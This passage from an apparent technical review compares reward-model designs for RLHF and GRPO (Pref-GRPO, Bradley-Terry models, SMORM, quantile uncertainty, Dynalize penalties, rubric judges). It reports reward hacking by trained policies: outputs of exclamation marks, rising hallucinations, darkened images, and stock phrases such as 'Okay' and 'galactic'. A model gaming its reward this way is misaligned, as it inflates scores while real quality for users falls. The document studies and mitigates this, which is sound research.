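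ArmoRM has lower variance than every Bradley-Terry model trained on its labels, as one would expect if rating-based scores are more compressed. The difference is modest in the fairest comparison, which is with the model trained without pairs from the policy (0.256 against 0.314). ArmoRM's final score is also a gated mixture of 19 ratings, so this is only weak evidence about regression in general.

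Razin and colleagues say that their conclusions also apply to GRPO, but their theorem concerns an objective without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. That division should remove much of the slowdown, because updates no longer shrink with the spread of the scores. A small spread would then slow learning under leave-one-out REINFORCE and magnify errors under GRPO.

### Pref-GRPO: win rates in place of scores

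The clearest reported case of magnified errors comes from image generation. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the image model FLUX.1-dev with GRPO on 5,000 prompts, with eight images per prompt. The reward came from a pointwise model, which scores one image at a time. Images generated from the same prompt look alike, so their scores bunched together, and GRPO turned trivial gaps between them into large advantages, a problem Wang and colleagues call "illusory advantage".

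With the HPSv2 reward model, the score kept rising while the images became severely oversaturated from about step 160. With UnifiedReward, the images gradually turned unnaturally dark. This is over-optimisation (many papers call it reward hacking), in which the reward model's score rises while quality by an independent measure falls.

Pref-GRPO replaces the score with a win rate. A second model compares every pair of images in the group, which makes 28 pairs for eight images. An image that wins six of its seven comparisons gets a reward of 0.86. GRPO then standardises the win rates as it would any other reward. As a control, Wang and colleagues computed win rates from UnifiedReward's own scores, counting the higher-scoring image in each pair as the winner.

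| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original FLUX.1-dev) | 61.3 | 62.9 | 22.42 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.8 | 59.3 | 22.62 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 | 67.3 | 22.88 |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward scores | 64.3 | 68.1 | 22.91 |
| Win rates from the pairwise model | 69.5 | 70.5 | 23.02 |

The first two benchmarks measure whether an image matches its prompt, and PickScore measures image quality and was not used to train any of the runs. Only training on HPSv2 lowered any of these results. The model trained on UnifiedReward scores improved on all three while its images darkened, so the evidence for that degradation consists of example images.

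The control, which converts the same scores to win rates, adds 0.7 points on UniGenBench, and switching to the pairwise model adds another 5.1. Most of the measured gain therefore comes from a different reward model, which takes both images as input and can separate two that would get almost the same score on their own. But the example images darkened much less in the control, which is why Wang and colleagues conclude that relative comparison is the key to stability.

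The proposed explanation is that win rates spread more widely than scores. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes this difference in spread. Four different scores, each compared with the other three, always give win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which GRPO turns into advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. It computes the same advantages directly from scores of 3.01, 3.02, 3.03 and 3.04.

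Converting scores to win rates changes the advantages only when the gaps between scores are uneven. For scores of 3.01, 3.02, 3.03 and 4.00, it lowers the top response's advantage from 1.73 to 1.34 and raises the second-best response's from −0.55 to 0.45, although that response is hardly better than the two below it. The conversion therefore limits outliers and makes near-ties count for more. Limiting outliers may explain the reduced darkening. Wang and colleagues argue that clipping large advantages would only dampen the updates, and a run with the original scores and clipped advantages would test this.

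GRPO's arithmetic is the same for text, but the scores may bunch together less. All eight images for a prompt started from the same random noise, whereas a language model's responses can differ in length, content and correctness. Win rates also wouldn't remove a bias like the preference for length, because if a reward model scores longer answers slightly higher, they also win their comparisons. Comparing all pairs raised the time spent on rewards from 3 to 7 seconds per step with eight images per prompt, and from 5 to 22 seconds with sixteen.

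### Over-optimising a Bradley-Terry model

A Bradley-Terry model also scores one response at a time, so a "pointwise" reward model may have learned from either ratings or comparisons. In *You Only Judge Once*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) used GRPO with two kinds of reward model to train a language model that also accepts images and video. One was a conventional Bradley-Terry model. The other takes all four responses to a prompt as input and scores them in a single pass, so it can compare them directly.

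The policy exploited the Bradley-Terry model in two of four training configurations. In one, it learned to answer every input with a string of exclamation marks. In the other, its hallucination rate rose from 39.6 to 52.1 percent. A third configuration, with a stronger KL penalty and a lower learning rate, avoided exploitation but scored slightly below the original model on WildVision, a benchmark of open-ended questions about images. The best of the four gained 1.2 points on that benchmark, compared with 5.6 for the policy trained with the multi-response model.

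Yang and colleagues blame absolute rewards, but two other differences could explain much of the result. Both runs in which the policy exploited the reward model used a KL weight of 0.02, against 0.05 for the multi-response run, so the penalty constrained the policy less. The Bradley-Terry model was also probably less accurate. When Yang and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model on the same smaller dataset, the Bradley-Terry model averaged 54.0 percent on six benchmarks and the multi-response model averaged 64.8. Running GRPO with identical settings and two equally accurate reward models would show whether joint scoring itself makes training more stable.

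The exclamation marks show that over-optimisation isn't specific to models trained on ratings. GRPO also discards the unit of the scores from both rating-trained and Bradley-Terry models, although only the rating-trained model's scores have a meaningful level to lose. The two kinds probably differ in which scores cause trouble. Regression scores bunch together where the model is uncertain and at the top of the scale. Bradley-Terry scores have no upper or lower limit, so a single extreme score is more likely to dominate its group. None of these studies trained policies on a regression model and a Bradley-Terry model built from the same data, so it is unknown which kind a policy over-optimises sooner.

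### SMORM: training on ratings and comparisons together

SMORM combines the two losses in the hope that each corrects the other's weakness. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, a team mainly from Pennsylvania State University and Amazon, put two scoring layers on one network. With $f(x,y)$ for the network's features, the loss is

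$$L = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs}}\big[\log\sigma\big(w_S^\top (f(x,y_w) - f(x,y_l))\big)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{ratings}}\big[\lVert W_M^\top f(x,y) - h\rVert^2\big].$$

The layer $w_S$ gives a single Bradley-Terry score, and $W_M$ predicts ratings of several attributes. Zhang and colleagues argue that a label recording only which response won lets the model learn shortcuts. Ratings of correctness, coherence and verbosity should force the shared features to represent each quality, making it harder for a bad response to score well. Comparisons, which are easier to collect, should in turn improve the features used to predict ratings.

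They support the first half of the argument with a theorem. Under certain assumptions, including a positive correlation between the two kinds of label, the average predicted rating $r_m$ and the Bradley-Terry score $r_s$ satisfy

$$r_m(x,y) \ge c\,r_s(x,y) - \varepsilon.$$

A high Bradley-Terry score thus guarantees a minimum average rating, but a larger $\varepsilon$ lowers that minimum. Because the theorem assumes that the features are bounded, some large enough $\varepsilon$ always satisfies the inequality. A response with a higher minimum can still have a lower average rating. If $c$ is 0.5 and $\varepsilon$ is 1, responses with Bradley-Terry scores of 6 and 4 have minimum ratings of 2 and 1, but their actual ratings could be 2.1 and 3.9.

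The experiments by Zhang and colleagues are better evidence. They trained reward models based on Gemma 2B with 80,000 comparisons from Skywork and ratings from HelpSteer2, then used them on prompts from a different dataset. A larger 7-billion-parameter model, trained on comparisons from that dataset, supplied the gold score, which stands in for true quality. The reward model's own score is the proxy.

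They tested PPO and best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The KL divergence of the best-of-$n$ policy from the initial policy is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so raising $n$ from 1 to 405 increases it from 0 to about 5. The table shows how the gold score changed during optimisation.

| Reward model | PPO | Best-of-n |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRM (Bradley-Terry plus a text-generation loss) | Rises | Falls |
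| ODIN (separate scores for quality and length) | Falls | Rises slightly |
| Separate Bradley-Terry and rating models, averaged | Rises steadily | Rises, but less than with plain Bradley-Terry |
| SMORM, Bradley-Terry score only | Rises well above the others | Rises well above the others |

When the reward model's training data and the PPO prompts came from the same dataset, the plain Bradley-Terry model showed the usual pattern of over-optimisation, in which the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose slowly and then fell. SMORM's gold score rose throughout. Reward models based on the larger Mistral 7B showed no clear over-optimisation on prompts from a new dataset, even when trained without ratings, although SMORM still did better. A stronger base model seems to solve part of the problem.

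SMORM was trained on human ratings that GRM and ODIN lacked, so some of its lead may come from having more labels. The averaged pair of separate models had the same ratings and did worse, which suggests that sharing a network helps. Another control could replace the ratings with NVIDIA's comparisons of the same HelpSteer2 responses. If the gold score rose as much, the benefit would not depend on the extra labels being ratings.

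Using the Bradley-Terry score alone worked about as well as averaging it with the predicted ratings, so the ratings evidently helped by improving the features and were not needed as a reward. Joint training also improved the rating layer, whose RewardBench score rose from 66.0 to 79.9 with Mistral 7B and HelpSteer2. The evidence on policies is limited because the policy had only 2 billion parameters and the gold score came from another comparison-trained model, which may share some of the proxy's errors.

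### Uncertainty as a brake on unreliable scores

One score that is far too high can also distort the advantages of a whole group. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, give an example in which a user asks for a brief, practical tip. A good short answer scores 8.0, and a long one full of bold text and buzzwords scores 20.0. The mean score of the four responses is 9.0, so GRPO gives the good answer an advantage of −0.15 and the bad one +1.66, close to the maximum of 1.73 for a group of four. If win rates replaced the scores, the good answer, which ranks second, would get +0.45, but the bad one would still get the largest advantage.

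Instead of a single value, Pan and colleagues train the reward model to predict several quantiles of the ratings a response might receive, using a separate output for each. For the quantile at level $\tau$, the loss multiplies the error by $\tau$ when the prediction is too low and by $1-\tau$ when it is too high. At $\tau = 0.9$, a prediction one point too low adds 0.9 to the loss and a prediction one point too high adds 0.1, so the best prediction is a value that 90 percent of ratings don't exceed.

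The reward is the predicted median rating. For a response rated 4, 4 and 1, the median is 4, while a model trained with squared error would learn to predict the mean, 3. The width of the interval between a low and a high predicted quantile measures uncertainty. The intervals are first adjusted using held-out ratings so that they contain the true rating as often as intended. During GRPO, responses with wide intervals influence the update less.

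This method needs ratings, because a comparison provides no target value for a quantile. Pan and colleagues report that it reduces over-optimisation and improves alignment compared with standard GRPO on HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. Their guarantee, however, assumes that new responses come from the same distribution as the held-out ratings. Training moves the policy away from that distribution, and over-optimisation tends to happen on the unfamiliar responses it produces. The intervals may still widen for those responses, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. Researchers could test the intervals by having people rate responses from late in training and counting how many ratings fall inside them.

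### Penalties written during training

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, look for the policy's tricks while it is learning them. In their method, Dynalize, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's responses every five steps, along with their scores. It describes undesirable patterns that the reward model seems to favour, such as starting most replies with "Okay". A smaller model then checks every new response for the patterns on the current list, and the reward becomes

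$$r_t(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda \sum_j h_j(x,y),$$

where $h_j$ is 1 if the response shows pattern $j$ and 0 otherwise. Patterns that no longer occur drop off the list.

Baldo and colleagues set the penalty $\lambda$ to 0.5 and used Bradley-Terry reward models. On that scale, one penalty offsets the reward advantage of a response that would win 62 percent of comparisons, and four offset the advantage of one that would win 88 percent. With a model that predicts ratings from 0 to 4, the same $\lambda$ would be half a point, and with ArmoRM it would be much larger than the usual gaps between scores. Baldo and colleagues also leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so small gaps in reward stay small.

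They trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps, once for clinical counselling and once for creative writing. The table shows scores on an outside benchmark for each task, at the best and last checkpoints.

| Reward | Counselling, best | Counselling, last | Writing, best | Writing, last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

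When the language model was trained with the reward model alone, the reward score kept rising while the benchmark scores fell. By the end, about 60 percent of counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The penalties improved both the best and the last checkpoints, so they did more than delay the decline, but both benchmark scores still ended below their peaks.

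Retraining the reward model on the patterns Dynalize had found didn't prevent over-optimisation, nor did training on multi-turn conversations. In both settings, Baldo and colleagues still got better results with penalties than without. But the method depends on the language model detecting a pattern, and a subtle factual error that the reward model scores highly would be harder to detect than a repeated word.

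### Scores from judges and rubrics

Absolute scores now often come from a prompted language model instead of a trained reward model. For mathematics and code, as Baldo and colleagues describe, developers mostly use rewards based on checks that a program can run, such as whether the final answer is correct. For open-ended tasks, many have a language model judge each response against a rubric, which is a list of written criteria. A response that meets seven of ten criteria could get a reward of 0.7. Like a HelpSteer2 rating, this score is absolute, but developers can change what it measures by editing the rubric instead of collecting new labels.

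GRPO normalises scores within each group of responses, so a small difference in scores can produce advantages as large as a big one would. If three responses meet seven of ten criteria and a fourth meets eight, the first three each get an advantage of −0.58 and the fourth gets +1.73. These would be the same if the first three had met none of the criteria and the fourth had met all ten. The whole update for that prompt then depends on a single criterion, which the judge may have assessed wrongly.

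Such mistakes are common enough to matter. UniGenBench, the benchmark from the Pref-GRPO study, works like a rubric, with Gemini 2.5 Pro answering up to five yes-or-no questions about each image. When five people judged 400 of these questions, Gemini agreed with the majority 83 percent of the time. At that accuracy, a judge would get about 1.7 of ten checks wrong on average, which is more than the one-criterion difference in the example. Text may be easier to judge than images, but it still seems worth checking a judge's error rate before GRPO magnifies differences that small.

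A rubric also rewards only what its writers thought to include. Baldo and colleagues note that psychiatrists agree poorly when rating responses, even with a shared, calibrated rubric. Baldo and colleagues therefore keep a preference model as the main measure of quality. They use written criteria only for faults, which are easier to describe once they appear in the policy's responses.
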